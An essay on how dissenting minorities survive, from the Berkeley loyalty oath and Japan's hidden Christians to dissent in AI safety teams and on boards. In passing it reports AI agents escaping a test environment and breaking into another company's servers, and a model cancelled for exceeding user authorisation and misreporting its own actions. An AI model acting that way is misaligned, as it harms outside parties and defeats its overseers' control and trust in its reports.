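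Probably few of the late signers had been persuaded that the oath was a good idea. By the summer the Regents were hardly arguing about communism. Arthur McFadden, a Regent who wanted the professors dismissed, admitted that no Regent had ever accused any of them of being a Communist. Since the spring, the professors had mainly learned that the Regents really would dismiss them.

People's ability to hold out depended a good deal on money. In the Deseret News' *50 years later professors still shudder over cold war loyalty oath* (1999), Ralph Giesey, a former teaching assistant, recalls that he refused to sign and lost his job. When the university offered him another contract, he signed because he felt he had no choice. The dismissed professors' salaries stopped in June 1950, and colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere raised money for them. Famous scholars could also find other work, as Kantorowicz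 did at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Some opponents signed the oath, so they don't appear in the count of non-signers. Wolfgang Panofsky, a young physicist, signed and turned down an offer from Columbia, telling his parents that little would be gained if everyone who cared about pure physics got angry and left. He resigned after the Regents' decisions that summer and later went to Stanford. Jackson attributes six departures from the physics department to the oath, including all four of its theorists. But *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty* (Crease, 2009) points out that one of the six, Robert Serber, had signed and left mainly because of a rift between two senior physicists. The statistics group lost Charles Stein for good, according to *A Brief History of the Statistics Department of the University of California* (2012). Across the university, 37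 people resigned in protest, which embarrassed the Regents but also left fewer opponents to speak in the Senate.

The same oath caused little trouble at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which the university also ran. A physicist who arrived there in June 1950 recalled in a letter to Physics Today that only about two of its 3,000 staff refused it. Berkeley's professors may have resisted more partly because they had a senate, a tradition of tenure and a Faculty Club to meet in. People who chose to work at a weapons laboratory may also have minded the oath less.

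The non-signers had formed the Group for Academic Freedom, with Tolman as chairman, and 20 of its members sued. An appeal court ruled for them in April 1951. In *Tolman v. Underhill* (1952), the California Supreme Court agreed that the university had to reinstate them, but on the narrow ground that state law already prescribed an oath for state employees, so the university could not add its own. By then the legislature had passed the Levering Act, which imposed a stricter oath on all state employees. The same day it decided *Tolman*, the court ruled against a man who had refused the Levering oath, in *Fraser v. The Regents of the University of California* (1952).

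The dismissed professors could return to their classrooms in spring 1953, and the last disputes over back pay took another year. Innis thinks they would probably have failed if they had not organised. That seems right, because a lawsuit takes money and patience. It doesn't take a majority, which the 20 plaintiffs had no chance of getting, since they could not outvote the Regents and most of their colleagues had signed the oath. They won back their jobs but did not end political oaths at the university.

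### The German pastors

In 1933 a pro-Nazi movement called the German Christians took control of Germany's new national Protestant church, under Bishop Ludwig Müller. Its leaders wanted to bar people of Jewish descent from church office. On 21 September the Berlin pastor Martin Niemöller and others founded the Pastors' Emergency League to resist this. Members pledged, among other things, to help colleagues whom the authorities punished. The League had about 2,300 members by the end of the month and just over 7,000 by mid-January 1934, more than a third of Germany's Protestant clergy.

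On 25 January Hitler received church leaders from both sides. Hermann Göring read out a transcript of a telephone call in which Niemöller had talked flippantly about the meeting, and the other church leaders quickly distanced themselves from him. The Ashburton Guardian's *Church and State* (1934) reported from Berlin that Hitler also threatened to cut off the church's state funding unless the two sides settled their differences. Within days the regional bishops, including some who had opposed Müller, declared their support for him. About 1,800 pastors left the League over the next few weeks, leaving roughly 5,200.

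Müller also withheld funds and approved a campaign of harassment by Nazi stormtroopers against pastors who opposed him. By summer, more than half of the regional churches had publicly handed him their authority, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Mitteilungsblatt der Bekennenden Kirche gegen die Kirchenpolitik der Nationalsozialisten (ca. 1934)*.

The League still had just under 5,000 members in 1938, however. It had lost a quarter of its membership in a few weeks, then very little over four years. The pastors who stayed after January 1934 had already seen what could happen to members. They also had the support of a larger organisation, as the League had grown into the Confessing Church, which in October 1934 declared itself the only legitimate Protestant church in Germany and set up its own governing councils. It later ran its own seminaries.

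But most Confessing Church pastors still depended on salaries from regional churches. The state helped collect those churches' taxes and increasingly controlled their budgets. In 1937 the regime restricted the Confessing Church's collections and banned its training of new pastors. The police arrested hundreds of its clergy that year, including Niemöller. German History in Documents and Images' *Die Bekennende Kirche* describes it as an internally divided minority whose institutions were largely destroyed by the mass arrests after 1936.

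In April 1938 the head of the Protestant church administration in Prussia ordered all pastors to swear loyalty to Hitler or lose their posts. Many in the Confessing Church wanted to refuse, but at the end of July its own Prussian synod decided that pastors could take the oath, and most did. Soon afterwards it became known that Martin Bormann, a senior Nazi official, had written in a letter that the oath was an internal church matter and that the party did not care whether pastors took it.

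Some of the Confessing Church's leaders helped run the Protestant churches after the war, so it didn't vanish as a movement. Its opposition to the Nazis was narrower than its reputation suggests. Most members wanted to protect the church from state control, and many supported other Nazi policies.

### Christians without priests in Japan

Japan's hidden Christians lasted much longer, even though they risked execution rather than dismissal. Catholic missionaries arrived in 1549, and by the early seventeenth century Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. The government banned the religion nationwide in 1614 and executed thousands of believers over the following decades. The last known priest died in 1644. In 1865, villagers from Urakami, near Nagasaki, told a French priest in a newly built church that they shared his faith.

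The hidden Christians had survived by complying in public. Every household had to register with a Buddhist temple, and in many places officials made people step on an image of Christ or Mary to prove that they were not Christians. Hidden Christians stepped on the image, then said a prayer of contrition at home. The prayer let them comply without treating it as defection, an option that the California non-signers and the strictest German pastors did not have.

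Japan's hidden Christians lived by farming and fishing, so no church or employer could cut off their pay for what they believed. They met in private houses. In Urakami, one lay leader kept the religious calendar, another baptised children, and others passed messages to each household. Catholic teaching allows anyone to baptise in an emergency, so they could keep baptising after they lost their priests.

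Nearly all new hidden Christians were the children of existing ones. If each generation had as many children as adults and 95% of the children kept the faith, a community would retain 63% of its size after nine generations, or about 225 years. If only 80% did, it would retain 13%. Strict secrecy kept out informers, but it also kept out converts who could have replaced the children who left. Only tens of thousands of hidden Christians remained by the 1860s.

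The beliefs of Japan's hidden Christians changed during the ban on Christianity, and people recited prayers in a mixture of Japanese, Latin and Portuguese that they no longer fully understood. After the government stopped enforcing the ban in 1873, many rejoined the Catholic Church, but others preferred the rites their families had handed down. Their separate communities had survived two centuries of persecution, but they have since shrunk to very small numbers as young people moved away and nobody took over the hereditary offices.

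### Neural networks out of fashion

Researchers who worked on neural networks between the late 1960s and the 1980s had trouble getting grants and academic respect. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple networks that learn from examples. They proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable connections could not solve some easy-looking problems, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. They also suspected, wrongly, that networks with more layers would not be much better.

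Funding for artificial intelligence was already moving towards programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and the book helped to justify the shift. Some neural-network researchers changed subject, often for good reasons, since computers were slow and there was no widely known way to train networks with several layers.

Others carried on where AI specialists didn't control the funding. James Anderson worked on models of memory in Brown University's psychology department. Teuvo Kohonen was at a technical university in Finland, and Kunihiko Fukushima worked for Japan's public broadcaster, which was interested in vision. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, applied a similar learning method to filtering signals. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who later interviewed many of the people involved, concluded that the field had never stopped in the way its popular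 history suggests.

Universities also gave neural network researchers a supply of students. In the 1970s Geoffrey Hinton did a doctorate at Edinburgh under a supervisor who had lost faith in neural networks but let him continue. In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting in California of people from several disciplines, and a book followed. When better training methods became widely known in the 1980s, a scattered group of experienced people was ready to use them. Neural networks are now the basis of nearly all leading AI systems.

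Unlike the hidden Christians, these researchers could publish, attend conferences and argue with their critics. They could still persuade people, and outsiders could check their results.

### A separate church that died out

A minority can have its own institutions and still die out. In 1689, after William and Mary replaced James II, the English Parliament required the clergy to swear allegiance to the new monarchs. The Archbishop of Canterbury, eight other bishops and about 400 clergy refused because they had already sworn allegiance to James. They became known as nonjurors, and those who still refused after a six-month suspension lost their posts.

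The nonjurors soon formed their own church. They secretly consecrated two new bishops in 1694, and their successors kept consecrating others for most of the next century. They worshipped in private chapels and rented rooms. Some worked as tutors, writers or chaplains to sympathetic families, and richer supporters gave them money. They were on good terms with many people in the Church of England. They also negotiated, unsuccessfully, for union with the Eastern Orthodox churches.

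Yet the nonjurors attracted few new members. Their clergy had lost their parishes, and most parishioners stayed with the parish church. One reason for separating also weakened with time. Several prominent nonjurors returned to the Church of England in 1710, after the last of the original bishops had died or given up his claim, because they thought no one was left with a better right to the office than the current bishops. The rest split a few years later over how to celebrate communion, and most, but not all, reunited in 1732. Support for James's descendants faded after the failed rising of 1745. The last English nonjuring bishop died in 1805.

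A similar group survived in Scotland. William's government abolished bishops in the Scottish church, so whole congregations that wanted them had to worship separately, especially in the north-east. They suffered harsher legal penalties than the English nonjurors, but they could draw members from families, and their reason for separating didn't depend on who was king. After the Stuart claimant Charles Edward died in 1788, they agreed to pray for George III, and their church still exists.

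### Income, recruitment and outside help

The five main cases differ in who paid the dissenters and in how they replaced the people they lost.

| Group | Income | New members | Meeting places | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California non-signers | University salaries, then donations and other jobs | Almost none | Faculty Club and Senate meetings | Open support from other universities |
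| Confessing pastors | Mostly church salaries under growing state control | Students, until the state banned their training | Churches and parish halls | Parishioners and churches abroad |
| Hidden Christians | Farming and fishing | Their own children | Private homes | Daily contact, with their faith hidden |
| Neural-network researchers | Jobs in several disciplines and countries | Doctoral students | Laboratories and small workshops | Open publication and debate |
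| English nonjurors | Patrons, teaching and writing | A few converts and ordinations | Private chapels | Friends in the established church |

Both groups that lasted earned their living from people who did not require them to give up their views. The California and German dissenters mostly depended on the institutions they opposed, and suffered their sharpest losses when those institutions threatened their jobs or funds. Even a modest income that the majority does not control can therefore help members of a minority a good deal.

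The nonjurors show that independent income isn't enough. It helps keep existing members from leaving or giving in, but it doesn't replace those who die or retire. The hidden Christians had children to replace them and the neural-network researchers had students, but the nonjurors had too few of either. Recruitment mattered less for the California professors because their dispute lasted three years, short enough for 31 people to see it through.

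Having more than one source of support also helps. If one funder had paid for all research on neural networks, a single decision could have ended it. California's government could not stop a research institute in another state from hiring Kantorowicz, but the German state could ban collections and seminaries nationwide.

Five cases cannot show that any of these conditions caused a group to last. The groups faced very different dangers and wanted different things. The hidden Christians could consider their faith preserved if one village kept it, but the non-signers wanted to change a university's rules. To survive, the hidden Christians also gave up all attempts to persuade their neighbours for more than two centuries.

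### The groups nobody remembers

Historians know much more about minorities that lasted than about those that collapsed. The hidden Christians of Urakami are famous because they were still there in 1865. Many other Christian communities in Japan died out after their last believers stopped teaching their children, and some left no trace except in police records. Similarly, few people have written the history of research programmes whose last supporters retired in the 1970s without students.

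Studying only the groups that survived can make a common feature look like a cause of survival. Suppose that 100 dissenting groups form, 80 of which have their own income, and that ten survive. A historian who finds that eight of the ten survivors had their own income might conclude that it protected them. But eight of 80 and two of 20 are both 10%, so the groups with their own income survived no more often than the rest. To find out whether income helps, the historian would also need to know how many of the 90 groups that disappeared had their own income.

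A group's survival also doesn't show that it was right. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many laboratories tried and failed to repeat the result, and most physicists concluded that the effect wasn't real. A small minority kept working on it. They held regular conferences from 1990 and, for some years, had a laboratory in France funded by Toyota. Independent income and institutions protected this minority just as they had protected research on neural networks.

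The groups differed in what they could show people who did not already agree with them. By 1989, researchers at Bell Labs had trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and anyone who doubted it could check its answers against the envelopes.

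## Dissent inside AI safety teams

The scientists who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s could do so because AI specialists did not control their funding. Safety researchers at AI companies are more like the California professors. The company they may have to oppose pays them and often gives them shares, and it controls the unreleased models and the computing power they need for their work.

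### What a safety team can do

Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them behave as intended, and design safeguards against misuse. When members think a model isn't ready for release or a research plan is too risky, they have roughly five options. They can advise managers against going ahead, delay the release or research, escalate the dispute to someone outside their management chain, refuse to do the work, or publish their objections.

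| Action | What more people add | What formal authority adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | More tests, and more voices in meetings | A guaranteed hearing before the decision |
| Delay | Little, unless the launch needs their work | The power to stop the launch |
| Escalate | Some credibility | A named recipient who can overrule managers |
| Refuse | Fewer colleagues who could take over the work | Protection from dismissal |
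| Publish | Company for anyone the employer might punish | Permission, or a law that protects publication |

One person with the power to delay a launch can do so alone, while 20 advisers can only recommend it. Employees who dissent by refusing to do the work depend more on their numbers. If one engineer in ten refuses to run the final tests, a manager can ask another, but if all ten refuse, the company has to find replacements or reconsider the launch.

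At OpenAI, safety staff mostly advise. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Management decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Adding members to the group would not give it a veto.

A safety team's authority also affects what happens when the team shrinks. Suppose a model needs 24 safety tests, each test takes one person a week, and the launch is four weeks away. Six people can finish in time, but four can complete only 16 tests. If the launch date is fixed, losing two people means the company releases the model with eight tests undone. If the rules forbid a launch until the tests are complete, the same loss delays the launch by two weeks. Managers then have a reason to hire more testers, but also to shorten the list of tests.

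### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI is the best-documented case, largely because many of the people who left have publicly explained why. In July 2023, it set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the team then disbanded and OpenAI spread its work across the company.

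Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, emphasised his complaint that he had struggled to get enough computing power. Even a large group of researchers has little evidence to show a sceptical manager if it can't run experiments.

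The only public estimate of how much OpenAI's safety staff shrank comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company. He told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, but he could not speak for all of them, so the drop does not show that OpenAI lost 14 dissenters. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about AGI's risks.

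In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned, and the company dissolved his team. He objected to growing restrictions on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that he also expected to be more persuasive outside the industry because, he said, people often dismiss its warnings about AI as hype. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had commented on a draft of Brundage's announcement, so the parting seems to have been friendly.

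Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. Futurism's *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* quotes her farewell message, which gave his departure and the end of the team as reasons. This is an unusually clear case of one departure leading to another. Her former colleagues lost a second ally, although Campbell, unlike the ten employees in the threshold example, did not fall silent.

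A team can also lose authority without anyone leaving the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks, to a research project. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is an anonymous opinion, but a headcount would not have shown the change, since Mądry stayed at the company.

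### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader, Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had already made safety staff report to a research leader once in the previous two years.

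Such a merger could help dissenters. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may hear about a risky plan months before launch, when it is still easy to change, while a separate team may hear about it last. But a leader responsible for both new abilities and safety can settle disputes between the two before anyone higher up knows about them. Integration can also isolate people. If a company moves ten sceptical researchers from one team into ten product teams, each may be the only sceptic when their team makes a decision.

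In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI said that these leaders all reported to Jain and that the team still existed. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This could matter if, for example, the biology and cybersecurity leads each considered a model barely acceptable, because someone would still have to judge the two risks together. Jain could do that if she had the time and staff.

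The next major decision showed that safety tests could still stop a launch after the merger. In late September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

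The cancellation may not be a victory for dissent, because there is no public sign that Jain had to overcome a majority. OpenAI's managers had their own reasons for caution. In July a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

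On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter denying wrongdoing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model, or acting improperly in their dealings with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the break-in. They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

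Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's technical contact for METR and wrote that "Talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that IT hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

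OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It cited a breach of trust but did not describe what the three had done. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought this explanation gave too little detail. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes him as saying that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but that the type of information involved matters a great deal in judging a step as drastic as dismissal.

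OpenAI had made a similar accusation in 2024, when it fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. AI companies need to keep secrets, since a leaked safety test could help someone misuse a model. But safety staff often have to discuss their work with outsiders, so a vague rule about sensitive information puts them at greater risk of being accused of leaking than most other employees.

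For those still at OpenAI, the three researchers' most important claim is that the dismissals and the way OpenAI talked about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if the dismissals were justified. If employees know that some kind of message to METR can get them fired but not which kind, it is safest to send none. In the threshold model, dismissals like these remove three speakers and raise the thresholds of many others. A precise explanation from OpenAI would probably limit this effect.

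The letter is weak evidence of how large the effect was. Its writers no longer worked at the company, had a stake in the dispute, and did not report how many colleagues had gone quiet. Anonymous staff surveys from before and after the dismissals would be more informative, as would monthly counts of staff's written objections.

The dismissals also differ from the harmless departure in Asch's experiment, in which the subject's partner left to see the dean. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. His dismissal gave colleagues good reason to worry about their own jobs, even though it didn't suggest he had changed his mind about safety.

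### A resignation in The Atlantic

Two days after the dismissals became public, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and had just resigned. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. OpenAI's usual approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a model, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

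Robinson thought that sprinting from one launch to the next left too little time for care. He didn't blame a missing rule or his former colleagues, whom he described as smart and hard-working. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

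The disagreement is mainly about how bad the next failure could be. Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and easy to reverse, and it may be the only way to discover some of them, because nobody can yet predict everything a new model will do. AI researchers understand their models much less well than nuclear engineers understand their reactors, but that is also a reason to want wider safety margins, particularly for agents that can break into other companies' computers.

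Robinson's career shows that a person can do a lot without having the power to delay anything. According to 爱范儿, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and supervised the reports, yet he concluded that the culture was "broken". Online critics quoted by the same site suggested that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own. That would be useful, although owning shares can discourage people from criticizing a company as well as give them the money to do so.

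Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the dismissals. Robinson also wrote that three and a half years made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. Either mass departures or rapid hiring could explain this. At a company that doubles its staff every year, fewer than one employee in eleven would have been there that long even if nobody had ever left.

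### Google and Anthropic

Google fell out with its critics over publication and confidential files before OpenAI did. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

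In May 2021 Google announced that it would double its AI ethics staff to 200. Google's announcement shows that a company can expand its safety or ethics work soon after losing its best-known internal critics. The new staff may do valuable research and raise their own objections, but they also know what happened to their predecessors.

Growth can be a better sign when it comes without such a dispute. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which means it had nearly doubled. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank by almost half during the same months. These figures don't measure how often managers took the staff's advice.

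Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. By the summer of 2022 they had trained a first version of their chatbot, Claude, but they delayed its release for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. People worried about safety could delay Claude because they were running the company. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead by waiting, and the delay did not stop other companies from releasing chatbots.

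People with misgivings leave Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards there, resigned in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. His letter was about more than AI, so it's hard to say what Anthropic could have done to keep him. In the same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Because people resigned for different reasons, that month's resignations can't simply be added up to measure concern about catastrophic risk.

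Contracts can also keep departing staff from explaining why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some who left quietly before then may have had criticisms they did not voice. The number of OpenAI's public critics does not prove that it treats dissent worse than its competitors do, because employees elsewhere may have stricter contracts or attract less interest from journalists.

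### Staying or leaving

Dissenters who stay can see problems early, fix some of them without publicity, and make it easier for others to object. Staying is much less useful if managers ignore them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that the public never learns which researchers asked for more testing or how often a launch changed as a result. A dissenter who prevents bad decisions in private may therefore appear to outsiders to have achieved nothing.

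Those who leave to speak out usually get attention once, and their knowledge of unreleased models soon goes out of date. They may have more lasting influence if they move to an organisation with some power over the company. In April 2025, for instance, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The next month OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. Many other people had opposed the plan, so the decision can't be credited to the former employees alone.

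Others have gone into testing and regulation. Beth Barnes left OpenAI's alignment team and later founded METR, which OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Paul Christiano, who had led that alignment team, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Their departures weakened OpenAI's alignment team but eventually helped people outside the company examine its work.

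Founding a rival gives dissenters the most authority, since they can set their own rules, but it also adds another company to the competition that makes everyone hurry. Anthropic's founders had the power to delay Claude in 2022 but not ChatGPT, which their former colleagues released. Whether founding a rival reduces risk overall depends on whether the new company's example changes the others' behaviour more than its products speed them up.

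Staying therefore seems most valuable for people who have authority or who see information that no one else would act on. Leaving makes more sense for someone whose objections get no response and who has a regulator or evaluator to go to. A departure also affects colleagues more on a small team, because a researcher who leaves a team of two leaves the other member with no ally.

### Legal protection and written dissent

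California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies that train the most computationally demanding models from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters when the company says it dismissed the person for another reason, such as careless handling of files.

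The largest developers must also let safety staff report anonymously and give anyone who does a monthly update on the company's response. These updates could encourage people who keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. Anonymity is less reliable in a small team, though. If only four people know about a failed test, a manager can quickly guess who reported it.

The act has important gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary product engineer may not qualify. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators, so a researcher who took a concern only to METR probably couldn't rely on it. A court can order a company to reinstate someone, but only after colleagues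 have seen that person leave.

The European Union's rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former workers as well as employees. People who go straight to the public generally get protection only in certain cases, such as when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger.

These laws protect people who report a danger or an offence. They do less for someone who thinks a model needs another month of testing, which is a more common disagreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had procedures for disagreements like this. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to endorse it and give written reasons, which go to the official who has to sign the decision. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three reviews it, including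 one member from a list the employee proposes, and the employee can appeal against the outcome.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used this second procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The commission rejected his argument in 2014 but published the file, so outsiders could judge both sides' reasoning. Peck got a written answer without needing allies. However, some employees who have used the procedure say that their careers suffered.

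An AI company could attach signed objections to each launch decision and require managers to answer them. This would preserve dissenters' reasons even after they leave. It would work less well under a deadline, because a three-month panel review is of little use when the launch is next week, unless the launch has to wait. Managers at an AI company would also be judging objections to their own plans, whereas the nuclear commission has no product to sell.

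Dissenters therefore also need someone to appeal to outside the management line. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published a "right to warn" letter, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. The signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and independent experts. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In October 2024, Anthropic promised its staff a way to anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the executive in charge of the policy, with a route to the board for reports about that executive. But this does not cover objections that the policy itself is too weak.

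OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows why it matters who receives an appeal. Altman helped lead the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, so an employee who thought he was wrong about a launch would have been appealing partly to him. He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and OpenAI gave the remaining members, all directors from outside its management, the power to delay a launch.

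## Dissent on oversight boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch, but many bodies that oversee technology companies can only give advice. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive by a 4–2 vote, whereas a company is free to ignore an advisory panel that votes 8–4 against a product. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, makes binding rulings on individual posts but can only recommend changes to the company's policies.

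On either kind of board, a dissenting member's position depends on who appointed them and who can decline to reappoint them. Suppose a company fills four seats a year on a 12-member panel that has just voted 8–4 against one of its products. If it replaces four of the eight critics with supporters when their terms end, the next vote will be 8–4 in favour, even though nobody has changed their mind or been dismissed.

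Members also need information, and most of it comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of board meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. They reported that the boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed and disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. Managers may have avoided proposals they expected the board to reject, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the directors were timid. But a director who sees one option and has no staff to work out another can do little except accept it or ask for more time.

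### The vote to remove Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four critics of Altman were enough to remove him. On a board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote.

Toner gave her reasons on The TED AI Show, in the episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that Altman had withheld information for years, that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that he had misinformed directors about the company's few formal safety processes. McCauley testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. She said the directors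 had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected this picture of him at the same trial (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped start the process by confiding his worries to Toner. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and he compiled a 52-page document at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

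The four voted to fire Altman on 16 November and announced it the next day. Toner said they had told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy protected the vote, but it meant the staff had heard none of the case against him. The directors were still reluctant to explain themselves afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes. McCauley testified that the board, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

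The directors had the power to decide, but they were a small minority in the company and had not tried to persuade the rest of it. By Monday 20 November, more than 500 of about 700 employees (Fortune, 2023) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board resigned. By the next day, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

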